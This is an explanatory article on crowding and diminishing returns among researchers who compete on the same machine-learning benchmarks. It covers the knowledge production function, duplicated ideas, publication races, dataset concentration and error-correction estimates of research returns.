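# Crowding and diminishing returns among researchers working on the same machine-learning benchmarks

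## What do crowding and diminishing returns mean in benchmark research?

In the economics of research, crowding is the loss of output per researcher when others work on the same problem at the same time. Economists also call it the stepping-on-toes effect. It is one form of diminishing returns, in which each additional unit of effort yields less than the one before. Both ideas come from the study of industrial research and economic growth. They also apply to machine learning because many researchers in the field work on shared problems and publish their scores.

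The shared problems are benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with a dataset and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the basic method as splitting the data in two, letting everyone train on one part however they like, and ranking the models on the other. In MNIST, an old and famous benchmark, the data are images of handwritten digits and the score is the share of digits that a model identifies correctly. The best score reported so far is called the state of the art. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the state of the art on a relevant benchmark, so many people have reason to try to beat the same score.

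Research effort is the amount of work going into a problem at a given time. Nobody records the hours that people spend on a benchmark, so analysts usually count authors or papers instead, and the result depends on whom they count. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the example of computer chess, where one could count the people who build the leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count grows much faster, because it starts from a lower base. Neither count includes the computing power that researchers use for experiments.

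### Where the question came from

Interest in the subject grew out of a finding about other industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that the research effort behind various technologies rose steeply while research productivity fell. They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Sustaining that steady growth of 35 percent a year came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

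In an earlier draft under the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found similar results for other cases. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for seed yields and by around 10 percent a year among American listed companies. For the United States economy as a whole, it halved every 13 years. Bloom and colleagues counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, rather than by head count, so equipment counts too and less talented, lower-paid recruits count for less. Research productivity for cancer, however, rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

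Economists could explain an apparent fall in research productivity across a whole economy without diminishing returns. Research might be spreading over more products, while the number of people working on each product and their productivity stay the same. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied single technologies. The same reasoning favours studying individual benchmarks in machine learning, since the number of papers in the field could grow without any one benchmark becoming more crowded.

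Several people have since asked whether machine learning fits the pattern. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, built an index of the field's progress from patents, publications and benchmarks, and found exponential growth at roughly constant rates over long periods. Steady growth alone doesn't show whether the field fits, because sustaining it may have taken ever more research effort, as it did with Moore's law. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents evidence of a growing "burden of knowledge", the amount a newcomer must learn before contributing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that ideas probably do get harder to find in AI research, but that it is unclear whether the slowdown has begun or whether automated research will raise productivity first. None of this separates crowding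 from the other reasons a researcher might add less; doing so requires an equation.

### The knowledge production function

The equation goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models, Paul Romer's of 1990 above all, made the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of researchers, so that twice as many researchers would mean twice the growth, permanently. Jones argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicts this, and proposed a modified version. In the form that economists now commonly use, it reads:

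growth of A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

A is the technology level, an index of how good the methods are. "Growth of A" is its proportional rate of improvement, say 10 percent a year. R is current research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace for the field. The exponent λ (lambda) is the percentage rise in the growth of A when R rises by 1 percent. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast proportional progress gets harder as A rises. If A is 1 percent higher, the same effort produces growth that is about β percent slower. Romer's model is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0.

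A benchmark score is usually a poor choice for A. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, while the equation suits a quantity that can keep growing exponentially if effort does. Erdil and colleagues point out that for a given series it may be unclear whether to use the number itself, its logarithm or its exponential. Analysts can instead express progress in computing power. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* does this for the chess program Stockfish, converting each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. An analyst can do the same for a benchmark by estimating how much less computation a newer method needs to reach a fixed score. A is then inferred from the data, so any estimate of λ or β depends on the assumptions behind that inference.

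Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that 100 researchers improve a technology by 10 percent a year. If another 100 join, the speed of progress rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41, to about 14.1 percent a year, and output per researcher falls by 29 percent. The newcomers add 4.1 percentage points, compared with 10 from the original 100. Doubling the original speed would take 400 people in total. In a field of any size, the last person to join adds λ times the average contribution, which here is half. If λ were 1, the 200 researchers would improve the technology by 20 percent a year, and output per researcher would not fall.

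A value of λ below 1 indicates crowding but does not identify its cause. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jones and Williams (1999) explain it as duplication, which can be accidental, as when two people independently find the same improvement to inkjet printing, or deliberate, as in a patent race. Bloom and colleagues add that a rapid expansion may also draw in less able people. They also note a suggestion in the literature that λ could exceed 1 if researchers help each other enough. They expect λ to be lower when effort suddenly doubles within a year than when the same increase is spread over a long time, so an estimate of λ is specific to the period over which the analyst lets effort vary.

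### Crowding, harder ideas and saturation

Crowding depends on how many researchers are currently working on a benchmark. With λ at 0.5, if half of them left, the average output of those who stayed would rise by 41 percent.

The exhaustion of easy ideas depends on what people have already found. It is present when β is above 0, and no departure of colleagues would relieve it: a lone researcher starting from today's state of the art still faces the problems that earlier researchers could not solve cheaply. The two effects appear side by side when one divides the equation by R to get research productivity:

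research productivity = θ R^(λ−1) A^(−β)

Research productivity falls as R rises if λ is below 1, and falls as A rises if β is above 0. Since effort and technology usually rise together, a fall in research productivity could come from either effect or both. Bloom and colleagues assumed for their main results that λ is 1, which attributes the whole decline to ideas getting harder to find. When they tried 0.75 instead, the annual decline shrank from 5.3 to 4.1 percent for the American economy and from 6.8 to 5.1 percent for Moore's law. They still concluded that ideas are getting harder to find, but changing this one assumption attributed about a quarter of the measured decline to crowding.

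Saturation is a property of the benchmark. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling that the evidence suggests. MNIST is the standard example. The best methods reach about 99.87 percent accuracy, which leaves about 13 mistakes on its 10,000 test images. A much better method of reading handwriting could hardly raise that score, although a harder test of the same skill might show the improvement at once. Research may therefore be as productive as ever after scores stop rising. An economist who uses raw scores as the technology level risks mistaking the lack of room for improvement on the benchmark for a low λ or a high β.

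### Absolute gains and percentage growth

The point that readers most often miss concerns β. It is natural to take a positive β to mean that past work gets in the way of future work. That is true of percentage growth and may be false of absolute gains. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A gives the equivalent form:

absolute gain in A per unit of time = θ R^λ A^(1−β)

If β lies between 0 and 1, the exponent on A, 1 − β, is positive. Each advance then makes the next absolute gain easier, which economists call the standing-on-shoulders effect. But the gain grows more slowly than A, so a constant *percentage* improvement still requires ever more effort. Absolute gains get harder too only when β exceeds 1. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares that situation to a pond stocked with 100 fish, in which each catch makes the next one more difficult. The exponent 1 − β reflects the net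 effect of earlier discoveries, which both help later research and leave fewer easy discoveries to make.

The table shows what the same research effort yields after the technology level has doubled, as a multiple of what it yielded before.

| β | Absolute gain | Percentage growth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Romer's model |
| 0.2 | 1.74 | 0.87 | Moore's law |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Constant absolute gains |
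| 3 | 0.25 | 0.13 | The US economy, roughly |

Jones (2022) gives the values of β for Moore's law and the American economy in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, assuming that λ is 1. Research productivity fell faster in the chip industry than in the economy as a whole, even though β is far smaller for chips. This happened because research effort grew much faster in the chip industry, which raised A and lowered research productivity. A steep fall in research productivity therefore doesn't prove that a field's problems are unusually hard.

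Some of the dispute over whether ideas are getting harder to find is about whether to measure progress in absolute or percentage terms. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* uses the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research effort stayed roughly constant while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from around 100 to around 150, so annual growth fell from 1.5 to 1 percent. Bloom and colleagues would call that a decline, while their critics see constant effort producing constant gains. Both descriptions are correct, and both correspond to β = 1 in the equation. Growth economists prefer percentages because their models need exponential growth in technology to explain exponential growth in incomes. The reason to prefer percentages is less obvious for a benchmark, so any claim that progress on one has become harder needs to state how progress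 is measured.

### Returns to research effort

How much does extra effort achieve in the long run, once both exponents have done their work? The answer is the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

If R stays fixed, the equation implies that A^β rises linearly at the rate βθR^λ. If R were 1 percent higher throughout, A^β would rise λ percent faster, and A would eventually be λ/β percent higher. When effort instead grows exponentially, technology on a steady path grows r = λ/β times as fast as effort.

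Because r is a ratio, fields with different values of λ and β can have the same r. For example, r is 2 in a field where λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, and also in one where λ is 1 and β is 0.5. In both fields, permanently doubling the number of researchers would eventually make the technology four times as good as it would otherwise have been. But the doubling would initially speed up progress by only 41 percent in the more crowded field, where λ is 0.5, compared with 100 percent in the other.

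This also explains why r is much easier to estimate from long-run trends than crowding is. For the American economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives two pairs of values. The first is Bloom and colleagues' estimate that β is 3.1 if λ is 1. The second, used in the growth calculations, sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. The first pair implies no crowding and the second a fair amount, yet r is almost the same, at 0.32 and 0.31. To find λ, one must see how progress responds when effort departs from its trend, or observe researchers getting in each other's way.

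## How do researchers on the same benchmark crowd each other out?

Researchers on the same benchmark crowd each other out when one person's work reduces what another's adds to the state of the art. They seldom obstruct each other directly, since anyone can download the data and run experiments independently. But two teams may try the same idea, or a good idea may lose to a slightly better one. Teams may also hurry to publish first, or repeat a failure that nobody reported. Some steps have to wait for earlier ones, however many people are available. Less able late entrants and scarce computing power can also lower output per researcher, but those are separate explanations.

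### Duplicated ideas

Suppose that a benchmark offers 100 equally attractive ideas, and that each researcher picks one without knowing what the others have picked. A researcher passes over any particular idea 99 times out of 100, so the chance that all N researchers pass over it is 0.99^N. The expected number of different ideas that they try is therefore:

100 × (1 − 0.99^N)

This comes to about 40 ideas for 50 researchers, 63 for 100 and 87 for 200. The second hundred researchers add only about 23 ideas, although they are just as able and work just as hard as the first hundred.

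The amount of duplication depends on the number of researchers relative to the number of ideas. If there were 1,000 ideas, 100 researchers would try about 95 different ones, with very little duplication. A discovery that opens up many new directions can therefore relieve crowding even if nobody leaves. Assuming that all ideas are equally attractive understates duplication, because researchers follow fashions. If there were 100 ideas and half of all choices fell on ten popular ones, 100 researchers would try about 48 different ideas instead of 63. But researchers also talk to each other and read each other's papers, so they should duplicate less work than people choosing blindly.

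Independent reinvention is common in machine learning. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) lists 14 features of neural networks that have each been invented independently at least three times. Attention, which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others, and normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network on a common scale, each have five independent origins, or four if the origins must be in different application domains and share no authors. But many of the inventors worked on different problems, such as language and vision, so the list is weak evidence about researchers who share a benchmark.

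A closer case is GoogLeNet and VGG, two image-recognition networks that separate teams developed in parallel. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give them as an example of similar papers appearing at about the same time. The two designs differed and later researchers used both, so the parallel work was not clearly wasteful.

There is also some evidence against widespread duplication. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, searched 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, for papers that redirected later research, and found that simultaneous discoveries were much rarer than in physics. But the search looked for influential papers and used only citations within the conference, so it would miss two teams that spent the same month on the same small improvement.

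Estimates of how often researchers duplicate each other's work have to come from outside machine learning. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) covers studies using NHANES, a public American health survey that many teams search for links between exposures and diseases. Of 3,465 studies of selected links, 411 (about 12 percent) were effectively redundant. As with a benchmark, many independent teams use the same public data, though they don't compete for a top score. Counts of published papers probably underestimate duplicated effort. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, point out that researchers often abandon a project after a rival publishes first, and abandoned projects do not appear in publication data.

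### Only the best result counts

Returns can diminish even when no two attempts are alike, because the state of the art is a maximum. Suppose that each attempt would improve on the current record by a random amount, drawn independently from an exponential distribution with an average of one point. Small gains are then common and large ones rare. If N teams make one attempt each, the expected gain of the best is:

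1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

The last of N attempts has a one-in-N chance of beating all the others, and when it does, it beats the runner-up by one point on average. The best of 10 attempts gains about 2.9 points, the best of 20 about 3.6 and the best of 40 about 4.3. Each doubling of the number of attempts adds only about 0.7 points.

Both calculations translate into values of λ, the exponent on research effort. In the first two rows of the table, progress is assumed to be proportional to the number of different ideas tried, and in the last two, to the best gain.

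| Researchers or teams | Output before | Output after | Rise | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 40 ideas | 63 ideas | 60% | 0.68 |
| 100 to 200 | 63 ideas | 87 ideas | 37% | 0.45 |
| 10 to 20 | 2.9 points | 3.6 points | 23% | 0.30 |
| 20 to 40 | 3.6 points | 4.3 points | 19% | 0.25 |

In both cases λ falls as more researchers join, but the knowledge production function treats it as a constant. An estimated λ is therefore best read as an average over the range of effort in the data.

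The low values in the last two rows depend on the assumption that only one improvement can be kept. If ten teams found ten improvements that all worked together, the field could gain ten points instead of 2.9, and λ would be 1. Benchmark research lies somewhere between these two cases. A better way of preparing the training data may combine well with a better network design, but two rival network designs may not combine at all.

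Teams also make less progress when they work at the same time, because they can't build on each other's results. Forty teams that each make one attempt from the same record gain 4.3 points in one round. If ten teams instead made one attempt each in four successive rounds, with each round starting from the previous winner's result, the forty attempts would gain 11.7 points.

Economists have long studied research as a search of this kind, but their best-known model has a different implication for λ. In Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, as Cunningham describes it in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, technological progress consists of random draws from a distribution, which determines the returns to research. Each draw is a whole technology, good or bad, rather than an improvement on the current best. Forty draws therefore have the same expected maximum whether researchers make them in one year or over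 four. Researchers don't crowd each other out in this model, and progress slows because the best technology so far becomes harder to beat as it improves.

The mathematics is simple for one common distribution, the Pareto, in which the chance that a draw exceeds the level A is proportional to A^(−α). When a draw does beat the record, it beats it by the same percentage on average however high the record is. If R researchers make one draw each per period and new records are rare, the expected growth of A is proportional to:

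R × A^(−α)

This is the knowledge production function with λ = 1 and β = α. So a record that flattens out because only the best result counts could reflect either crowding or harder ideas. It reflects crowding if teams build on the current record and their improvements displace each other, but mostly the exhaustion of easy ideas if every team starts from scratch.

Charles Jones has extended this line of work to ideas that combine existing components. If researchers can include or leave out each of 40 components, there are about a trillion possible methods, and a forty-first component doubles that number. If the quality of each method is drawn from an exponential distribution, each new component improves the best available method by about 0.7 points, with no sign of diminishing returns. The difficulty is finding that method among so many. Cunningham argues that if outcomes follow no pattern,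 progress is limited by how many candidates researchers can test, and choosing them cleverly does not help. If outcomes do follow a pattern, each result helps researchers predict the rest, so additional researchers are worth more if they share what they find.

The top score on a benchmark also depends on luck. If 40 equally good methods each received a slightly noisy score, the highest would tend to be higher than the best of 10. Karl and colleagues cite an analysis of contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, which found that the winner's margin in several contests was smaller than the noise in the evaluation. In such cases, more entrants raise the record without improving the methods.

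### Racing to publish

A rising record can make work obsolete before it appears. If the state of the art rises by two points a year, a project that takes nine months must beat the record that stood when it began by more than 1.5 points to set a new one when it comes out. If new entrants raise the pace to three points a year, the required gain rises to 2.25 points, and some projects that would have set a record no longer do. Such work can still be useful, since someone may combine its method with the new leading one. But a researcher who needs a record to publish has a reason to finish sooner.

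The best measurements of scientific races come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit these structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps each one hidden until about the time of publication. Because of this delay, Hill and Stein could identify teams that had finished the same structure without knowing of each other. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

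Losing did less harm than scientists feared. Projects that lost were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published, and the losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners. Teams that learned of a rival's paper at an earlier stage took 1.4 years longer to get from data collection to depositing a structure. They used the time to widen their projects, and often built on the winner's findings.

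Racing can also lower the quality of research. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used proteins' known characteristics to predict how many citations their structures would attract, then compared proteins near the top and bottom of that ranking. Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The link between potential and low quality was weaker among publicly funded groups whose task was to cover many kinds of protein and who cared less about being first. This suggests that competition accounts for at least part of the gap, though important proteins may also be harder to work out. Other scientists later recovered most of the lost quality, but usually had to run a new experiment. Hill and Stein put the total cost of these improvements since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

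Late, unexpected duplication is probably less of a problem for machine-learning researchers than for structural biologists. Structural biologists are unusually secretive, and a protein has one correct structure, so a second team's answer is a close substitute for the first. Machine-learning researchers post most of their work early, and a benchmark allows many different solutions. The pressure to hurry seems similar, though. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 academics in AI and human–computer interaction and found that fear of losing priority was one reason for posting preprints (papers made public before peer review). One doctoral student said that people used to spend a year on a good problem, but that they now had to look for easy results and either get them quickly or give them up.

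According to *Position* (2025), a critique of the AI conference system, the number of papers per AI faculty member doubled within a decade to more than 4.5 a year. The increase is consistent with researchers racing each other, but larger research groups and better tools could also explain it.

Theory gives some reason to expect that racing to be first makes results less reliable. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* simulates a scientific community in which rewards for being first lead researchers to use smaller samples over time, making the average study less informative. The equivalent on a benchmark would be to report one training run instead of several. The net effect of racing on λ is uncertain, because haste produces results earlier but also makes them worse. A record of top scores would show the earlier results at once, but not the later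 work of checking and redoing them.

### Failures that nobody publishes

Ordinary duplication happens when researchers choose the same idea at about the same time, but if failures stay unpublished, they can go on duplicating each other for years. Suppose a promising idea takes a month to test and doesn't work. If 20 teams each try it and don't publish the result, they spend a total of 20 months learning what one team could have found out in a month. With 40 teams, the total time doubles and nobody learns anything more. If the idea had worked, the first team would have published it and the rest could have moved on.

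Karl and colleagues define a negative result in machine learning as one where researchers cannot show that a method performs significantly better than existing ones. They argue that researchers tend to drop such work because reviewers look for improvements on the state of the art. Others may then run similar experiments, often at considerable computing expense. They conclude that the number of people in the field has made it inefficient, and they call on conferences to accept more negative results. Theirs is a position paper, and they do not measure how often researchers repeat each other's failures. Hill and Stein mention the same problem in science generally, citing work by the economists Akcigit and Liu on how undisclosed dead ends lead to wasted effort.

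Publishing every failure might not solve the problem. A new method may fail because of a programming error or badly chosen settings, so a second attempt is sometimes worthwhile. Writing, reviewing and reading the reports would also take time. In the simulated community described above, large rewards for negative results made matters worse by encouraging smaller samples, presumably because a small, inconclusive study is an easy way to get a negative result.

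Incentives can also discourage researchers from publishing failures. Karl and colleagues cite a game-theoretic study in which both society and the competing researchers prefer failures to be published only when competition is not too fierce. If that is right, researchers are least willing to publish failures on the most crowded benchmarks, where doing so would save the most work.

### Steps that have to wait

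Some research doesn't go faster when more people join, because each step depends on the one before. A team can't study a trained model's errors until the training has finished, and other teams can't build on a method before they have heard of it. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fifth of a project has to happen in sequence and people can divide the rest perfectly, ten people finish 3.6 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 4.8 times as fast, and no number of people can finish more than five times as fast.

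The same limit applies to a whole field. Suppose it takes six months to invent a method, test it and let others learn of it. Four generations of methods then take two years, whether 50 people or 500 work on them. The larger group can expect a better winner in each generation, but not one ten times better, because the expected best result grows more slowly than the number of attempts. Faster communication can shorten each generation, which adding people does not do. Huang notes that preprints have cut the time an idea takes to spread in this field to months. How much benchmark research has to wait for earlier results in this way is an empirical question, and the case for this mechanism rests far more on logic than on data.

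### Where the crowds form

These effects should all be strongest where many people work on few benchmarks. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined how machine-learning papers used datasets between 2015 and 2020. It grouped the papers into 133 tasks, such as image generation and face recognition, using data from Papers With Code, a website where researchers catalogued papers, datasets and results.

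For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they all use a single one. By 2020 the median coefficient across tasks was 0.60, close to the figure for incomes in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's data. After controlling for task size and age, the coefficient rose by about 0.11 over the five years. The trend was weaker for language tasks, and its direction there depended on the statistical model.

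Those figures describe the field before large language models dominated it. In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the datasets in more than 100,000 papers published at 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Use of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs and for years the leading benchmark in image recognition, peaked in 2022. From 2023, the number of papers using MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, rose sharply. So researchers moved to new benchmarks within a few years. The supply of benchmarks grew too, as the share of papers about benchmarks rose from 10 percent in 2022 to 18 percent in 2025. Xue and colleagues tracked the use of particular datasets, not how unevenly use was spread across all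 of them, so it is still unclear whether concentration has kept rising.

Two reviews from 2026 suggest that research in some specialities remains concentrated on a few datasets. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) covers 73 papers on a technique for learning from data in which one category is rare. Of the 775 datasets in these papers, 552 appear only once, while about half of the papers use some version of the same three datasets. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in research on recommending products and films, where a few benchmarks are popular and many are rarely used.

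Concentration is an imperfect measure of crowding. Researchers built ImageNet to test object recognition, and others now use it to test image generation. Two teams that use it for these different tasks don't compete for the same score. A Gini coefficient also measures how papers are spread across benchmarks, not how many there are. If the number of papers doubles and the coefficient stays the same, the popular benchmarks become twice as busy.

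Similar solutions from researchers who share a benchmark would be a more direct sign of crowding. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models. They counted two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. If the models' errors were independent, pairs would have agreed by chance on an average of 62 percent of images, but they actually agreed on 85 percent.

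Something similar happens with language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard with four answer choices, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with an expected 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

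Neither comparison accounts for some questions being harder than others. Two unrelated models will both tend to succeed on easy images and fail on blurred ones. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) allowed each question to have its own difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, most of the excess agreement between language models shrank or even reversed. That doesn't prove the models are independent, because the only evidence of a question's difficulty is how many models get it wrong. The similarity among OpenAI's models seemed to vanish when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, and it returned as they added models from other companies. The 23-point gap in the ImageNet study therefore probably overstates how alike the models are, by an unknown amount.

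Even real similarity between models is only indirect evidence of duplicated research, since quite different methods can learn the same mistakes from the same training data. When the methods are also similar, additional attempts raise the expected best result by less. If 40 attempts consist of ten groups of four near-copies, the expected best gain is 2.9 points, the same as for 10 distinct attempts, rather than the 4.3 points expected from 40 distinct attempts. The pursuit of records may encourage such copies. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites Koch and Peterson's argument that small improvements to proven methods are the safest choice when publication depends on beating the state of the art.

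### What offsets crowding

Sharing a benchmark also helps researchers. Koch and colleagues point out that a well-funded institution can pay to collect and label the data, after which anyone can take part. Public software lets people test an algorithm with little effort, and an agreed score lets them compare results without waiting for peer review. Some concentration is necessary, since a benchmark becomes a trusted measure only after many people have examined it.

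Public leaderboards list the best scores and often link to the methods behind them, which reduces duplication by showing researchers what already works. They do little to stop researchers from repeating failed approaches, which seldom appear on them. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that preprints also reduce duplicated effort, and that their date stamps protect authors from losing credit to a rival.

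Not all of this sharing raises λ. A shared dataset that doubles every researcher's productivity, however many researchers there are, raises the constant θ instead, and the next person to join still increases total output by the same small percentage. Sharing offsets crowding only if additional people improve what everyone uses, for example by fixing errors in a common program or releasing a trained model that others can adapt.

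Similarity between models also has an advantage. Researchers who keep choosing methods by their scores on the same test images may fit the peculiarities of those images. Mania and colleagues proved that this risk is smaller when the models are similar. At the level of similarity they observed on ImageNet, their guarantee covered about four times as many models as a standard guarantee.

Finally, some duplicated work is useful as replication. In the protein races, the losing paper received 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations, so other scientists evidently found some value in it. Mania and colleagues describe a project in which researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Scores generally fell, but models that did better on the old tests also did better on the new ones, which is good evidence that years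 of competition had produced real improvements. Because such work sets no records, an estimate of λ from top scores leaves out its value and overstates how much of the crowd's effort is wasted.

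## What did the error-correction estimates for machine-learning benchmarks find?

*Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 University of Cambridge dissertation, is the most direct attempt to measure crowding in benchmark research. Besiroglu compared progress on 93 benchmarks with the amount of research behind it and found that the contribution of each additional researcher declined rapidly. The estimates come from error-correction models, which economists use for quantities that trend over time. The reliability of the findings depends on how such a model estimates λ and β from two rising series.

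### The trouble with trends

If you plot almost any two upward-trending series against each other, the points will lie close to a line. This would happen with the number of machine-learning papers and American house prices, which both rose steeply between 2012 and 2020, although neither caused the other. An ordinary regression treats every year as new evidence, so it makes the relation look very precise, when the data may show only that both series went up.

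Economists can remove the trends by comparing yearly changes instead of levels. But the knowledge production function ties the growth of A to the *level* of research effort, and a regression on changes alone would not capture the effect of that level. If a field expanded from 100 to 1,000 researchers and then stayed at that size, the yearly change in effort would be zero, but the field would still progress faster than if it had stayed small, at least for a time.

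In the 1980s Robert Engle and Clive Granger worked out a way to keep both kinds of information, using cointegration. Two series are cointegrated if each trends or wanders without limit but some weighted difference between them stays within bounds. Papers and house prices are not cointegrated, because if house prices crashed, nothing would pull them back towards the number of papers. When two series are cointegrated, gaps between them tend to close. An error-correction model estimates the long-run relation and how fast the gaps close.

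Economists were already studying national research systems in similar terms. A 2007 article by Laura Bottazzi and Giovanni Peri examined how research and innovation move together across countries in the short and long run. It is part of the literature behind *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), a statistical review of estimates of crowding.

### From the production function to a regression

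Taking logarithms of both sides of the production function gives:

log (growth of A) = log θ + λ log R − β log A

If the technology level on a benchmark has grown at a stable rate for years while the number of researchers kept rising, the left side of the equation is stable, but log R and log A both trend upwards. The right side, λ log R − β log A, can then be stable only if the two trends cancel, which means the two series must be cointegrated. In the long run, log A rises by λ/β for each unit that log R rises. This slope is r, the returns to research effort.

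This equation is difficult to estimate directly because its left side is the logarithm of a growth rate, which is undefined when growth is zero, and many benchmarks go a year without a new record. Erdil and colleagues describe a regression of this kind and warn that it works only if the technology level rises in every period. An analyst can lengthen the periods until each contains some progress, but this obscures changes in effort within each period.

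The error-correction form has growth itself on the left, so years without progress cause no difficulty. If growth stays near a steady rate g, a rise of 1 percent in the growth rate amounts to 0.01 × g. Multiplying both exponents by g therefore gives a good approximation:

growth of A = constant + gλ log R − gβ log A + short-run terms

Here R and A are the previous year's values. The short-run terms are recent changes in effort and technology, which allow for delays such as the time between starting a project and publishing it. The same equation can also take this form:

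growth of A = constant − gβ (log A − r log R) + short-run terms

Apart from a constant, the expression in brackets is the gap between the actual technology level and the level that current effort would support in the long run. This gap is the "error" in the model's name. Growth slows when technology is above that long-run level and speeds up when it is below it. The coefficient gβ is the share of the gap that closes each year.

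Testing for cointegration also guards against the more basic mistake of estimating r when research effort has no effect on technology. Suppose the number of researchers made no difference and technology improved at a constant average rate for other reasons, such as faster computers. Both series would still trend upwards, and dividing one growth rate by the other would still produce a value of r. But if effort then ran ahead of its trend for a few years, technology would not catch up. Erdil and colleagues argue that any serious measure of research effort should at least allow an analyst to reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, but they found that the available measures often do not.

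### A worked example

In an invented example, a benchmark's technology level has grown by 12 percent a year and research effort by 20 percent, both continuously compounded. An economist who fits the equation finds coefficients of 0.036 on log R and −0.06 on log A. Dividing their sizes by 0.12, the steady growth rate, gives λ = 0.3 and β = 0.5, so r is 0.6. This matches the trends, since 0.6 times 20 percent is 12 percent.

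If the number of researchers suddenly doubled relative to its trend, progress would at first speed up by 23 percent, from 12 to 14.8 percent a year. The approximate equation gives 14.5 percent for a doubling. For a tenfold jump, it gives 20.3 percent when the exact figure is 23.9, so the approximation is poor when the number of researchers is far from its trend.

The doubling would eventually leave the technology level 52 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The coefficient of −0.06 means that 6 percent of the remaining gap closes each year, so closing half of the gap takes about 11 years. An economist with only eight years of data after the doubling would see about 39 percent of the adjustment, and many benchmarks don't stay in use even that long. Combining the records of many benchmarks helps only if λ and β are similar across them.

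Crowding reduces output per researcher by (1 − λ) times the growth of effort, which is 0.7 × 20, or 14 percent a year. Past progress makes absolute gains easier, because β is below 1, and adds back (1 − β) times the growth of technology, which is 0.5 × 12, or 6 percent. Absolute gains per researcher therefore fall by about 8 percent a year. Past progress makes percentage gains harder, which adds β times the growth of technology, also 0.5 × 12, or 6 percent, to the 14 percent reduction from crowding. Percentage growth per researcher therefore falls by 20 percent a year.

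The 20 percent annual decline in research productivity matches the growth rate of effort because, if progress is steady, percentage growth per researcher must fall exactly as fast as the number of researchers rises, whatever λ and β are. With λ = 1 and β = 1.67, there would be no crowding, but r would still be 0.6 and research productivity would still fall by 20 percent a year, entirely because ideas were getting harder to find.

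The two cases differ in how growth responds to unusual years. If effort is 50 percent above its trend one year, growth rises from 12 percent to 13.6 percent when λ is 0.3 and to 18 percent when λ is 1. An error-correction model can detect this difference if effort departs from its trend often enough and the record isn't too noisy, but smooth growth in both series makes λ and β hard to estimate separately.

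### The choice of index

The choice of technology index affects some of these results and not others. Suppose one economist defines A as the inverse of the error rate, so that halving the errors doubles A. Another defines A by the computing power that better methods save, and finds that each halving of errors corresponds to a fourfold saving. The second index is the square of the first, so it grows by 24 percent a year instead of 12.

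For the second economist, λ is still 0.3, but β is 0.25 instead of 0.5 and r is 1.2 instead of 0.6. The table shows how much of the yearly change in output per researcher comes from crowding and how much comes from past progress.

| Output per researcher | Effect of crowding | Effect of past progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain, first index | −14% | +6% | −8% |
| Absolute gain, second index | −14% | +18% | +4% |
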